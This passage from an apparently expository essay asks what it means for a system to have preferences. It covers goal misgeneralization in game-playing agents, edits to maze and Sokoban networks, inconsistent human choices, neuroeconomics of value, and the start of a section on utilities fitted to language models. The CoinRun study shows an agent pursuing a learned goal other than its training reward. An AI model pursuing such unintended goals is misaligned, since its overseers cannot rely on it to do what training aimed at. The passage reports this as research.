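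The definition is too generous in another respect. A theorist could suppose that the world has only one possible state and that every action is equally rewarding. The beliefs then never need to change, every action is optimal, and any machine qualifies. Block's machine can also qualify under a more interesting interpretation, because the condition on updating is hard to meet only for machines that forget things. Its internal state is its place in the table, which records the whole conversation so far. We can choose some starting beliefs, apply Bayes' rule to that conversation, and assign the result to that place. The machine then always updates correctly, and it is an agent if its replies are the best ones for some goal under those beliefs.

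### States that represent and cause

Representationalists require an internal state that carries information, has a content that could be true or false (or, for a desire, fulfilled or unfulfilled), and plays the right role in causing behavior. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) says that researchers usually apply this view to AI systems by picking a candidate state, listing what a belief or a desire does, and checking whether the state does it. One such list, based on Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's work, requires a desire to have a content, to have effects, and to fit most ordinary generalizations about desires, the most important being the link between desire and action in Stalnaker's definition.

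Block's machine doesn't meet these conditions. Its place in the table has effects, but that place is different in every conversation. No single state persists across conversations and accounts for all the replies in favor of sailing.

Dietrich and List's mentalism is less demanding, because it doesn't tie a preference to one event in the brain. A preference could be spread across many parts of the brain, which seems likely for people. That possibility also makes the view harder to test, because failing to find a single state for a preference would not show that the preference was missing.

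### Training reward and learned goal

Researchers can record and change every number inside a neural network, so networks that play games are good test cases for these criteria. An experiment with a simple platform game called CoinRun shows that a network trained on a reward does not necessarily want that reward, so researchers still need to look inside it.

In Langosco, Koch and colleagues' *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent starts at the left end of a level, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran on skillfully to the end of the level. They call it **goal misgeneralization** when a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for something other than what its training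 rewarded. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a similar agent that got the coin in 59 percent of levels. A program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and dropping right got it in 56 percent, so the agent probably ran into most of its coins by accident.

The training software used the reward to adjust the network's weights, but the reward was never an instruction inside the network. As long as the coin was at the far right, going right earned the same reward as going to the coin, so training could not distinguish the two. Similarly, an observer can't tell whether a mouse that has encountered only yellow cheese wants cheese or something yellow.

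The agent had two parts, an *actor* that picked the moves and a *critic* that estimated how much reward was still to come. The critic looks like the kind of variable Armstrong was searching for. Langosco and colleagues compared its estimates on 950 images from different stages of the game. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and although the training had rewarded coins, it made no discernible difference whether a coin was visible. The researchers then made the end wall passable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going right. The critic tracked something like value, but it did not control what the agent did, so it can't be where the agent's preferences are.

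It is less clear whether the actor has a goal at all. "Go right, and jump over anything in the way" may describe it as well as "it wants to get to the right." In a separate grid world, Langosco and colleagues applied Orseau's comparison of agents and devices to a policy that kept returning to its target's former location, and found a probability of 0.9999 that it was an agent. But the test counted every accessible square as a possible goal, which suits a policy that heads for a fixed place better than one that keeps moving right.

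More varied training reduces the problem. When just 2 percent of the training levels had randomly placed coins, Langosco's agent went for the coin much more reliably. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20 percent of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. The training objective matters too. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that a system trained to get a high average reward can learn the wrong goal even if its training is nearly optimal, because the average can hide failures in rare levels. It also proves that training the system to keep its worst-case regret low prevents this, since the worst case takes those levels into account.

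The order of training also has lasting effects. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find colored shapes in mazes. Twelve were trained to find a single object, such as a red cross, and the other 96 were trained on one object and then another. Brown and Young then tested each agent 100 times on each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, some of which had colors or shapes the agent had never seen. They used most of the pairs to give each object a score, modeling the agent as Boltzmann-rational. These scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 90 percent of the remaining pairs. The training did not require this consistency, because the agents only ever had one object to find at a time.

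Agents still valued features of the first object after training on a second object that lacked them, so the scores reflected more than the latest reward. If the two objects had the same color, the agent came to value that color more and valued the second object's shape less than it otherwise would have. Reversing the order of the two stages could therefore produce an agent with quite different preferences. Shape usually mattered more than color, but color mattered more in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, where an agent trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time. The reward was the same for color and shape, so no one could have inferred either result from the reward.

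### Changing where the network thinks the cheese is

Langosco and colleagues also trained networks to find cheese in mazes. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues examined one with 3.5 million weights. During its training, the cheese had always been within the top right 5 × 5 squares. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes to the top right. Across about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the two split, always guessing that the network would reach the cheese was correct 71 percent of the time. Predictions based on three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the fork in the path, were correct 82 percent of the time. The network was therefore more likely to go to the cheese in some circumstances than in others, and one constant goal wouldn't explain its behavior.

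The network has 128 *channels* about halfway through, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. The researchers found that 11 of them had high values where the cheese was. They replaced the values in these channels with values from another maze. The network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the network's choices mainly, but not only, by tracking the cheese.

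Next the researchers changed one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage to a high positive value. The network then often went to the matching part of the maze instead of to the real cheese. This gave the researchers only partial control, which was weaker for places far from the route to the top right. Editing all 11 channels helped only slightly. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must also track cheese in ways the researchers hadn't found.

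The edit to the channels, which Mini and colleagues describe as representations of a goal, may have changed something more like a belief. A person who wants cheese but has been misled about where it is will also walk to the wrong place. The researchers calculated a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activations in a maze without cheese from those in the same maze with cheese. Removing this vector made the network less likely to go for the cheese, and often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from it. Adding the vector made no difference, though it should have strengthened the desire for cheese if the vector represented that desire.

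Showing that an edit changed the network's preferences rather than its beliefs requires a separate way to identify those beliefs. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) attempts this by decoding an agent's internal map of its surroundings and judging its actions against that map.

### Reading a network's plan

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares and can't pull them back, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban well, although its designers gave it no search procedure and no model of the game. The network has three layers and goes through all of them three times before each move.

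The researchers tested whether the network represented its future moves. For each square of the 8 × 8 board, they recorded the direction in which the network would next push a box off that square and the direction from which it would next step onto the square, if it ever did either. They trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of a network's activations, to predict these directions. The probes did far better with the network's activations than with the board, so the network had already computed much of the answer. The predicted directions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the network wait five steps at the start of a level, the paths predicted its later moves more accurately.

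A plan that a researcher can decode might still have no influence on the network's moves. Bush and colleagues tested this on 200 levels where the player could take a short or a long route, and on another 200 where a box could. They altered the activations to remove the short route from the plan and add the first step of the long one. For comparison, they made equally large changes in random directions. They counted an edit as successful if the network then solved the level by the long route.

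| Layer edited | Player's route | Player's route, random edit | Box's route | Box's route, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

Edits based on the decoded plan did much better than random edits in every layer. Random edits sometimes worked, but their success varied a lot between directions.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read a similar network's plan without probes. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 stored future moves. For instance, a high value at a square in a "right" channel meant the network would push a box right from that square. Preventing these 59 channels from carrying information from one step to the next lowered the share of levels the network solved by 58 percentage points. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 11 points,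 and doing it to a random 37 of the 59 lowered it by 41 points.

The researchers also worked out how the network plans. It extends paths one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase its last few steps so that another path can take over. When two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

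This network is much more like the vacuum cleaner that searches than the one with the lookup table. It also does something close to what Kenton and colleagues require, even though its weights are fixed. Bush and colleagues give examples of it changing its plan when walls appear or disappear mid-level and so change what a move will achieve.

The network's goal is harder to locate. The experiments changed its route or its next move, and after a successful edit in Bush and colleagues' levels, the boxes still ended up on the targets. The network has channels that show where the targets are, but Taufeeque and colleagues don't describe anything like the vacuum cleaner's total, a number that would rise as more boxes reached the targets. The goal of getting boxes onto targets seems to lie in how the network builds its plans, starting from the target squares. The network would therefore have plans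 but no preferences under a criterion that requires a separate variable for the goal. It seems more reasonable to drop that requirement, since the network considers ways of getting boxes to targets, rejects those that won't work, and acts on what is left.

### What activation classifiers detect

Finding channels by hand takes a lot of work. A classifier that detected goals automatically would reduce that work, and Xu and Rivera tried to build one for the language model Llama-2-7B. They trained copies of the model further on mathematics problems, grading some copies on every token (a word or part of a word) in a text, some on ten random tokens, and some on only one. A classifier learned to identify a copy's kind of training from its activations. It still put the three kinds in the right order when the copies had trained on a different set of problems.

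Xu and Rivera count sparse training as a sign of goal-directedness because an agent that is seldom rewarded has to plan far ahead. This makes sense in a game where the only reward comes at the end, but grading a language model on one random token doesn't require it to look any further ahead. Over many texts, it favors the same predictions as grading every token, only with more noise. The classifier did detect a real difference in how the models had been trained, but that difference needn't have anything to do with goals.

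Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any classifier of this kind could work, because different systems may pursue the same goal by completely different internal means. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two sorting tasks, then used a second classifier to predict from the finished weights which task each network had learned. It did no better than chance. This is a good reason to be cautious about reading goals directly from weights, but the networks only sorted points into groups and didn't pursue anything, and the classifier had no data on them while they were running. Taufeeque and colleagues, who did study their network while it was running, found the same kinds of channels in four others that they had trained separately, although all five had the same design.

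Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that a goal may lie partly outside the system. If cheese is the only yellow thing around, a mouse that has learned to look for something yellow is looking for cheese, even though nothing in its head is specifically about cheese. A representationalist could accept this, because what a state represents may depend on what usually causes it. An investigator would then have to study the mouse's surroundings as well as its brain.

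### Whether internal findings need behavior

Friedman and Duede argue more broadly against relying on internal evidence. Suppose a probe finds a state in a language model that is active when a statement is true and that affects what the model writes. That state could be a belief, or it could be what philosophers call an *acceptance*, as when a lawyer takes a client's innocence for granted in court without believing in it. Both guide action, and both can occur across many subjects. But beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across settings, while acceptances depend on what is at stake. To tell them apart, a researcher has to vary the evidence and the stakes and see what the model does.

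The choice of labels causes a similar problem. Researchers looking for a map of the board inside a network trained on the game Othello got very different results depending on whether they labeled the pieces "black" and "white" or "mine" and "yours." Friedman and Duede mention a list of eight typical features of desire, including acting to bring something about, taking pleasure in it, and paying attention to news about it. They think a model's behavior in many situations may reveal more about such features than its activations do, and that even perfect access to its insides may be neither necessary nor sufficient.

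They support this with an example from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field, and they adjust their own fields when another fish comes close. Scientists had studied this response by applying signals to the whole fish. They realized only after watching fish hunt that signals across the whole body come mainly from other fish, while prey affects just a small area. When they applied signals to small areas, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

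The experiments on game-playing networks support much of this. Mini and colleagues had to move the cheese to show that a channel tracked it, and Bush and colleagues checked the plans they had decoded against the network's moves. But internal evidence can also reveal things that behavior can't. Block's machine would respond as the woman would to anything a tester could type, so no amount of varied testing would reveal that it was looking up its responses. Friedman and Duede largely set aside whether language models have mental states in the traditional sense, so the machine is less of a problem for them than for someone asking what it prefers.

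Knowing how a system works can also help predict what it would do if someone changed it. Taufeeque and colleagues studied a network that had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. They reasoned that on a much larger board its paths would fade before they were complete, so they multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4. The network then solved a 40 × 40 level.

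## Human brains: inconsistent choices and value signals

If anything has preferences, people do, so any of the criteria described so far that people fail is probably wrong. Researchers can't examine and alter a human brain as completely as they can a network that plays Sokoban. But psychologists and economists have tested people's choices for decades, and neuroscientists have recorded from animals' neurons while the animals chose.

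### Prices and choices that conflict

In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) describe three experiments with 261 male undergraduates. The students chose between pairs of bets. Each pair had a safer bet, with a good chance of a modest win, and a long shot, with a small chance of a larger win. Later the students priced each bet separately. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 students priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet.

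Lichtenstein interviewed one student who had made both decisions three times. Lichtenstein and Slovic give his bids in points:

| Bet | Possible win | Possible loss | Average result | His three bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 1,600, with probability 11/36 | 150, with probability 25/36 | 385 | 500, 650, 550 |
| Safer bet | 400, with probability 35/36 | 100, with probability 1/36 | 386 | 400, 400, 400 |

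He chose the safer bet all three times but always bid more for the long shot. If his bids reflected what each bet was worth to him, a dealer could sell him the long shot for 500 points, let him swap it for the safer bet, and buy that back for 400, leaving him with no bet and 100 fewer points. No utility function that gives each bet a single number fits both his choices and his bids.

Lichtenstein and Slovic explain the reversal by suggesting that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downward for the bet's other features. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so the size of the prize matters less. *Response-induced reversals of preference in gambling* reports the same reversals in Las Vegas, including for bets that lose money on average. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that a flaw in the experiments had caused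 the effect, but in 1979 they found it in their own experiments too.

The price a person is willing to pay can also depend on something unrelated to the product. In 2003 Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec published an experiment with 55 business students. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their Social Security number as a price in dollars and said whether they would pay that much for each of six products. They then stated the most they would pay for each one. For a cordless keyboard, the 20% of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average, and the 20% with the lowest offered $16.

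Yet each student's prices were sensible relative to one another. Almost all of them offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for a good bottle of wine than for an ordinary one. Someone who saw only one student's offers could fit a sensible utility function to them without suspecting that the dollar amounts depended on an arbitrary number. Later experiments with similar goods found much weaker effects, so it's unclear how much such numbers usually change what people offer.

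### Do people prefer in circles?

In 1969 Amos Tversky tried to produce circular preferences. He used five gambles whose chances of winning rose from 7 in 24 to 11 in 24 while the prizes fell from $5.00 to $4.00. Students saw each chance as a slice of a disk. The slices for neighboring gambles were nearly the same size, so Tversky expected students to ignore the difference and choose the larger prize. Between the first gamble and the last, the difference in chances was obvious, so he expected them to choose the better chance. He picked eight students who had shown this tendency in an earlier session and showed them each pair 20 times. For most of them, the gambles they chose more often in each pair formed the predicted circle.

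But the students didn't always make the same choice from the same pair. Suppose someone ranks gambles X, Y and Z in the order XYZ a third of the time, YZX a third of the time, and ZXY a third of the time. This person picks X over Y two times in three, and likewise Y over Z and Z over X. The majority choices form a circle, although the person never has circular preferences.

We can test for this by adding up the probabilities of those three choices. No ranking can include all three preferences at once, so for someone with changing rankings the sum can't be more than 2. Someone who really preferred X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, but chose the other option by mistake one time in ten, would reach 2.7. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argue for tests of this kind in *Transitivity of preferences* (2011). They reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and found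 no unambiguous evidence of circular preferences in individuals. Later attempts to repeat Tversky's experiment have also found few people who show the pattern he reported.

A drawback of this defense of transitivity is that no single utility function can describe a person whose ranking of gambles can change within an hour. The description requires a collection of functions and the probability of each. Tversky had himself suggested defining preference by probabilities.

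Transitive choices also don't show that someone compared the overall worth of the gambles. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, model people who compare two gambles one feature at a time. This procedure leads to transitive or intransitive choices, depending on the model's settings.

### Consistency scores for people and worms

A large test of GARP, the consistency condition for shoppers, gives a better idea of how consistent ordinary people are. Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman published it in 2014. Each of the 1,182 Dutch adults who took part made 25 decisions about how to divide a budget between two accounts, knowing that a fair random draw would decide which one paid out. The accounts' prices changed from one decision to the next.

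To score a person's consistency, economists recalculate what the person could have afforded if every budget were cut by the same proportion, and they increase the cut until no choices conflict. The score is the fraction of each budget that remains. The shopper who spent $10 each week when the other week's basket cost only $5 would score 0.5, and a perfectly consistent shopper would score 1.

The average score was 0.88, so most people came fairly close to maximizing some utility function. People who scored one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19 percent more household wealth, after the researchers allowed for income, education and other differences. Consistent people may manage their money better, although some unmeasured trait could explain both their scores and their wealth.

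A much simpler animal, a worm with 302 neurons, also passes. In *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023) held each worm at the border between two streams of liquid that contained different bacteria, one more nourishing than the other. The worm could swing its head between the streams while electrodes recorded every gulp. Diluting a stream gave the worm less food per gulp, just as a higher price gives a shopper less food per dollar. The researchers tested seven combinations of concentrations and found no violations of GARP in the worms' average choices. A utility function that economists often use for human consumers fit those choices well.

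This test was easy, since a worm that divided its gulps at random would pass 87 percent of the time. With a harder set of 11 budgets, random choices would pass only 6 percent of the time. Katzen and colleagues did not run the harder test, but they used the original data to predict the worms' choices and calculated that worms would pass at least 98 percent of the time. Each worm also had only one pair of prices, for 12 minutes, so no single worm could contradict itself, and the consistency was in choices averaged over about a hundred worms.

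Katzen and colleagues also prove that a chooser can't violate GARP if it never gives a food a smaller share of its gulps when that food becomes denser relative to the other. Even a mechanical head that swings like a pendulum, taking half its gulps from each stream whatever is there, would pass. If the two streams have densities of 1 and 2, the head gets 0.5 units of the first food and 1 of the second. If the densities are reversed, it gets 1 and 0.5. At the first densities, the second meal would have taken 1.25 times as many gulps as the head had, so the two choices don't conflict. An economist could say that the head maximizes the product of the two amounts.

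Unlike a pendulum, the worms shifted toward whichever food became more concentrated, and they ate mostly the less nourishing food when the other was dilute enough. But Katzen and colleagues couldn't work out what the worms were maximizing. It wasn't the total amount of food or the amount of the better food, and it probably wasn't growth. The team also recorded from a sensory neuron that responds to changes in food quality, and its activity matched neither the value of the food nor the fitted utility. They suggest that such neurons simply lengthen or cut short the swings of the head. The worm's choices may therefore fit a utility function that the worm doesn't compute, and we can't tell from a good score whether people compute one either.

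### Neurons that track the value of juice

Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad looked for such a quantity in monkeys choosing between juices. The Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity the orbitofrontal cortex and neuroeconomics* (2007) explains that a monkey that prefers grape juice may still take apple juice if there is enough of it. If the monkey takes one unit of grape juice over three units of apple juice half the time, grape juice is worth three times as much to it.

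In 2006 they reported that some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain area just above the eyes, tracked value on this scale. Their activity didn't depend on which side a juice appeared on or how the monkey had to move to get it. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* describes three groups of cells in this area. *Offer value* cells track the value of one of the juices on offer, *chosen juice* cells track which juice the monkey picks, and *chosen value* cells track how much the picked offer is worth. A chosen value cell should therefore be about equally active when the monkey takes one unit of grape juice and when it takes three of apple.

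Many neuroscientists took such findings as evidence that the brain compares unlike things on a single scale, or *common currency*. *Representations of Value in the Brain* explains that economic models of choice require such a scale, so neuroscientists who accepted the models expected to find one in the nervous system. Brain scans of people seemed to support this expectation. According to *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, the same few regions respond to amounts of money, pleasant smells and tastes, attractive faces and beautiful scenery. In one study, activity in part of these regions tracked the rate at which people traded money for a look at attractive faces. A single scale in the brain would be the human counterpart of the searching vacuum cleaner's total, a number that ranks the options and determines the choice.

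### The case against a common scale

Hayden and Niv (2021) argue in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* that the brain may be able to compute economic values but usually chooses without them. They define an economic value as a number that belongs to one item, applies to goods of any kind, and stays the same whatever else is on offer.

People can often choose without such a number. Someone choosing between an orange and a car only has to know whether they are thirsty or need to go somewhere. Someone choosing an apartment can compare rents, then sizes, then neighborhoods, and people in laboratory studies tend to look at one feature across all the options before moving to the next. Bees choose a new home in a similarly piecemeal way. Sites vary in about 20 respects, and each scout poorly assesses three or four of them. Scouts for different sites then compete to recruit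 other bees until one site wins. A swarm can therefore choose well even though no bee has worked out what any site is worth.

Hayden and Niv also question whether the neurons' activity reflects value. Experimenters infer value from choices, so anything that influences choice will correlate with value, including attention and how vigorously the subject is about to move. In a 1999 experiment, neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. This activity looks like the result of comparing the rewards, whereas value in a common currency should be an input to that comparison.

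They propose instead that brains learn policies directly. In an actor-critic program like the one that learned to play CoinRun, the actor becomes more likely to repeat actions that turn out better than the critic expected. Suppose four actions earn 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor might finish with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0 for these actions. It then always earns the maximum, but nothing in the actor records that 2 drops are better than 1, or that the fourth action is as good as the third.

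People sometimes choose as if they had learned in this way. In a 2015 experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, people learned which of two options won more often, and separately which of two others lost less often. The experimenters then had them choose between the worse of the winning options and the better of the losing ones. People tended to take the option that sometimes lost over the one that sometimes won. They had learned to pick the first and avoid the second, and they kept doing so even though the second was now the better choice.

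To show that neurons carry a value on a common scale, Hayden and Niv suggest testing whether the values can be added together. Suppose a monkey has learned that each of two pictures signals 0.1 milliliters of juice. When it sees them together for the first time, its neurons should respond as they do to a single picture that signals 0.2 milliliters. Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had tried this.

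### Replies and stimulation experiments

*Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* partly answers the point about comparisons. It confirms that offer value cells adjust their activity to the range of values on offer, but also finds that changing the range doesn't change which juices monkeys prefer. The brain must therefore correct for the adjustment before it reaches a decision. Other findings suggest that the cells do more than identify the coming reward. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* describes neurons in this area that respond to a smell associated with a juice, and respond less once the animal has drunk its fill of that juice.

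A stronger reply comes from changing the activity. In *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* (2020), Ballesta, Shi and colleagues passed electric currents through the area while monkeys chose between offers. Low currents biased choices in predictable directions, as if they had raised the value of particular offers. High currents made choices more erratic.

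Two years later, in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022) used even weaker currents. The monkeys saw one offer and then the other, so they could compare the two only once the second appeared. Current made their choices more variable when applied during the second offer, but not during the first. It didn't change the average rate at which they traded one juice for the other in either case, and they didn't fall back on favoring one side or repeating their last choice. The researchers conclude that neurons in this area help compare the offers.

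Experiments that shut down the orbitofrontal cortex have given mixed results. Mice became more erratic in their choices and relied more on repetition, but *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports no effect in rats. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, point out that animals don't need the area for simple choices between rewards they have already experienced. They describe an alternative view in which the area represents how a task works and helps predict what will happen, including how good the outcome will be. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* notes that several other regions also carry value signals and that interfering with those regions affects decisions. An animal might therefore cope without one of these regions even if it normally used that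 region to choose.

The stimulation experiments are good evidence that this activity affects choices, at least in monkeys choosing between juices, but weaker evidence for a common scale. When a current made the monkey choose an offer more often, the researchers inferred that it had raised the offer's value, but the current could have the same effect by directly strengthening the tendency to pick that offer. Adding up two rewards, as Hayden and Niv suggest, would test the scale more directly.

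If brains turned out to have no common scale for value, that would undermine the idea of a utility function stored in the head, but people would still have preferences. Someone who compares two apartments feature by feature and rents the quieter one has ranked it above the other. Dietrich and List require a mental state that explains such a choice, and that state needn't contain a number.

### Habits and goals

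Some actions may not serve any current preference. Around 1980 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed a test for this, now called **outcome devaluation**:

1. A rat learns to press a lever for sugar pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the rat eats pellets and then gets an injection that makes it ill. This continues until it refuses to eat them.
3. The rat returns to the lever, which no longer delivers anything.

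A rat that was pressing to get pellets should now press less than one that never came to dislike them. The last step uses no pellets because the rat could otherwise learn during that step that pressing leads to something unpleasant. This test changes how much the animal wants the result, unlike the previous section's test of changed consequences, which changes what an action leads to.

In 1982, Adams tested whether rats would keep pressing a lever for sugar pellets they no longer liked. Rats that had earned only 100 pellets in training pressed less, but rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as rats that still liked the pellets. Psychologists call the first kind of pressing goal-directed and the second a habit. An economist who looked only at the lever pressing would conclude that the well-trained rats still wanted the pellets, even though they would have refused to eat them.

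The two kinds of control depend on different parts of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. Damage to the outer part makes even heavily trained rats stop pressing for pellets they dislike, while damage to the inner part makes even lightly trained rats keep pressing.

David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues found something similar in people in 2011. They gave moviegoers either fresh or week-old popcorn. People who usually ate popcorn at the movies ate about as much of the stale popcorn as of the fresh, although they didn't like it. In a meeting room, people with the same habit ate less of the stale popcorn than of the fresh. Habits are harder to produce in people in the laboratory, though. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments that failed to create them through extra training.

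### Errors, construction or several systems

Many economists would explain these results by saying that people have **true preferences** and make errors when they act on them. This explanation fits the moviegoers well, since they said they disliked the popcorn they were eating. It is harder to apply to the student with the two bets, because his true preference might be the one in his choices or the one in his bids, and we can't tell from his answers which was the error. It's also hard to see how to find out what the keyboard was really worth to the business students, because any way of asking gives people some starting point.

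More observations of their behavior won't settle this without further assumptions, as the degenerate decompositions showed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes one such assumption, *resource rationality*: people make sensible use of limited time and computing power. A habit saves the work of planning, so it can be a generally good method even if it occasionally leads someone to eat stale popcorn. Under this assumption, decisions that someone thought about for longer get more weight. The assumption wouldn't help if the student thought hard about both bets and still gave conflicting answers.

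Lichtenstein and Slovic later proposed that people often construct a preference when asked for one, rather than reporting one they already had, and that different questions lead them to construct different preferences. This easily explains the reversals and the Social Security numbers. It also implies that there may have been no fact about which bet the student preferred before anyone asked. Hayden and Niv take the proposal as support for their own view.

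But something fairly stable must limit what people construct. The business students gave very different prices for a keyboard, yet almost all agreed that it was worth more than a trackball. The Dutch adults' choices were mostly consistent across 25 decisions. Construction is a good account of how people price unfamiliar goods, but it doesn't explain basic preferences well, such as the preference for food over poison.

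A person might also consist of several systems with different goals, like Wentworth's committee. The rat experiments are good evidence that separate circuits can control the same action, but they aren't evidence of separate goals, because the habit circuit keeps the rat pressing the lever whether or not the rat wants what the lever delivers.

Choices between money now and more money later seem a better place to look for rival goals. Samuel McClure and colleagues reported in 2004 that certain reward-related regions were more active when people could have money immediately, and suggested that an impatient system competes with a patient one. In 2007 Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher found that activity in some of the same regions tracked how much each person valued delayed money too, as we would expect from a single system. Neither study establishes that people contain rival agents, though the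 idea may still be a useful way to describe inner conflict.

Each of these accounts can be right about some choices. When Nora takes cake every evening, she may like it, she may be making up her mind each time the host asks, or she may have a habit. We could test for the habit by letting her eat cake until she was sick of it and then seeing whether she still took a slice.

### Building a utility function for a person

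Stuart Armstrong accepts that human preferences are contradictory, changeable, easy to manipulate and often undefined. In a 2019 research agenda, he therefore proposes to construct a person's utility function instead of discovering one. He would build it from *partial preferences*. Someone has a partial preference when they imagine two situations that differ in a few respects, ignore everything else, and judge one better. These judgments occur in mental models, so researchers would have to look for them in the brain or ask short hypothetical questions. Researchers would also have to make the normative assumption that such judgments count as preferences.

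The procedure collects a person's partial preferences, weights them by strength, extends them to situations the person has never considered, and adds them up. It also includes *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about one's own preferences. Suppose Nora gives the pleasure of cake a value of 5 and the harm to her health a value of −4. The total is 1, so she should have the cake. If she also wishes she cared less about dessert, and the procedure halves the weight of the pleasure as a result, the total becomes 2.5 − 4 = −1.5, so she should not have it.

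The answer depends on how much weight the procedure gives her meta-preferences, and her brain may not determine that. Armstrong knows that other reasonable procedures would produce other functions. He wants one good enough to avoid terrible results and doesn't claim that only one is correct. If Nora has no settled way of trading pleasure against health, her synthesized utility function is a proposal about how to treat her rather than a description of what she already wanted.

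Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to reducing people's values to a single number. They call preference a *thin* concept because it records that one option is better without recording why. People's reasons for choosing involve richer concepts such as beauty, honesty and health. Two people might prefer the same movie, one because it is beautiful and the other because it is short. A utility function that fit this choice equally well for both would not show that they will disagree about a beautiful four-hour movie.

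Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modeling a decision in three stages. A person *evaluates* the options separately by each standard that matters, *commensurates* the results by weighing them against each other as far as possible, and then *decides*. Someone might have to choose between poverty in a democracy and security without political freedom. The first option ranks higher on freedom and the second on security. The person may be unable to combine these into an overall ranking at the second stage, but still has to choose. As with the egg and the album, no utility function can represent a gap like this in a person's ranking.

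Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to treating freedom and security as two weighted inputs to a utility function, because this assumes people always have a rate at which they would trade one for the other. They also think that many standards are too complicated to treat as simple inputs. To judge whether an action was helpful, for example, we first have to work out what the other person was trying to do. They accept that utility functions are useful because they are compact, but think such functions describe people approximately at best.

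Their model doesn't require people to go through all three stages every time. Someone can store the result of earlier thinking as a habit, which is compatible with Hayden and Niv's view that brains often learn what to do without representing values. We can still explain the habit by the values that led to it.

The three-stage model can fit almost any choice if a theorist may give a person any standards and let the weights on them change with the context. The policy-matching utility has much the same weakness. The three-stage model therefore needs evidence about people's standards beyond the choices it is supposed to explain. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that some of this evidence could come from language, since the way people use words like "helpful" and "honest" reveals a good deal about what they mean by them.

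## Language models: fitted utilities and who would hold them

Unlike rats and maze-solving networks, language models can answer questions about what they would prefer. Researchers have therefore given them choice experiments like the ones psychologists give people, but with far more questions than a human volunteer would answer. The answers are quite orderly, but it is hard to show that they express preferences.

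A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Software picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. Developers first train the model to predict a large amount of existing text, then to respond as a helpful assistant.

### The standard experiment

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes. These include the model receiving a kayak or becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, global poverty falling by 10 percent, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each prompt gives two outcomes, labeled A and B, and asks the model to reply with the letter of the one it would prefer. The researchers ask each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders. If a model picks the kayak over a horse in 14 of 20 answers, they record a 70 percent preference for the kayak.

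The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, which is too many to ask about, so the software concentrates on outcomes that seem close in utility and that it has rarely compared.

The researchers then fit a *random utility model*, in which the utility of an outcome varies from one answer to the next. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which measures how much its utility varies. The probability of choosing x over y is

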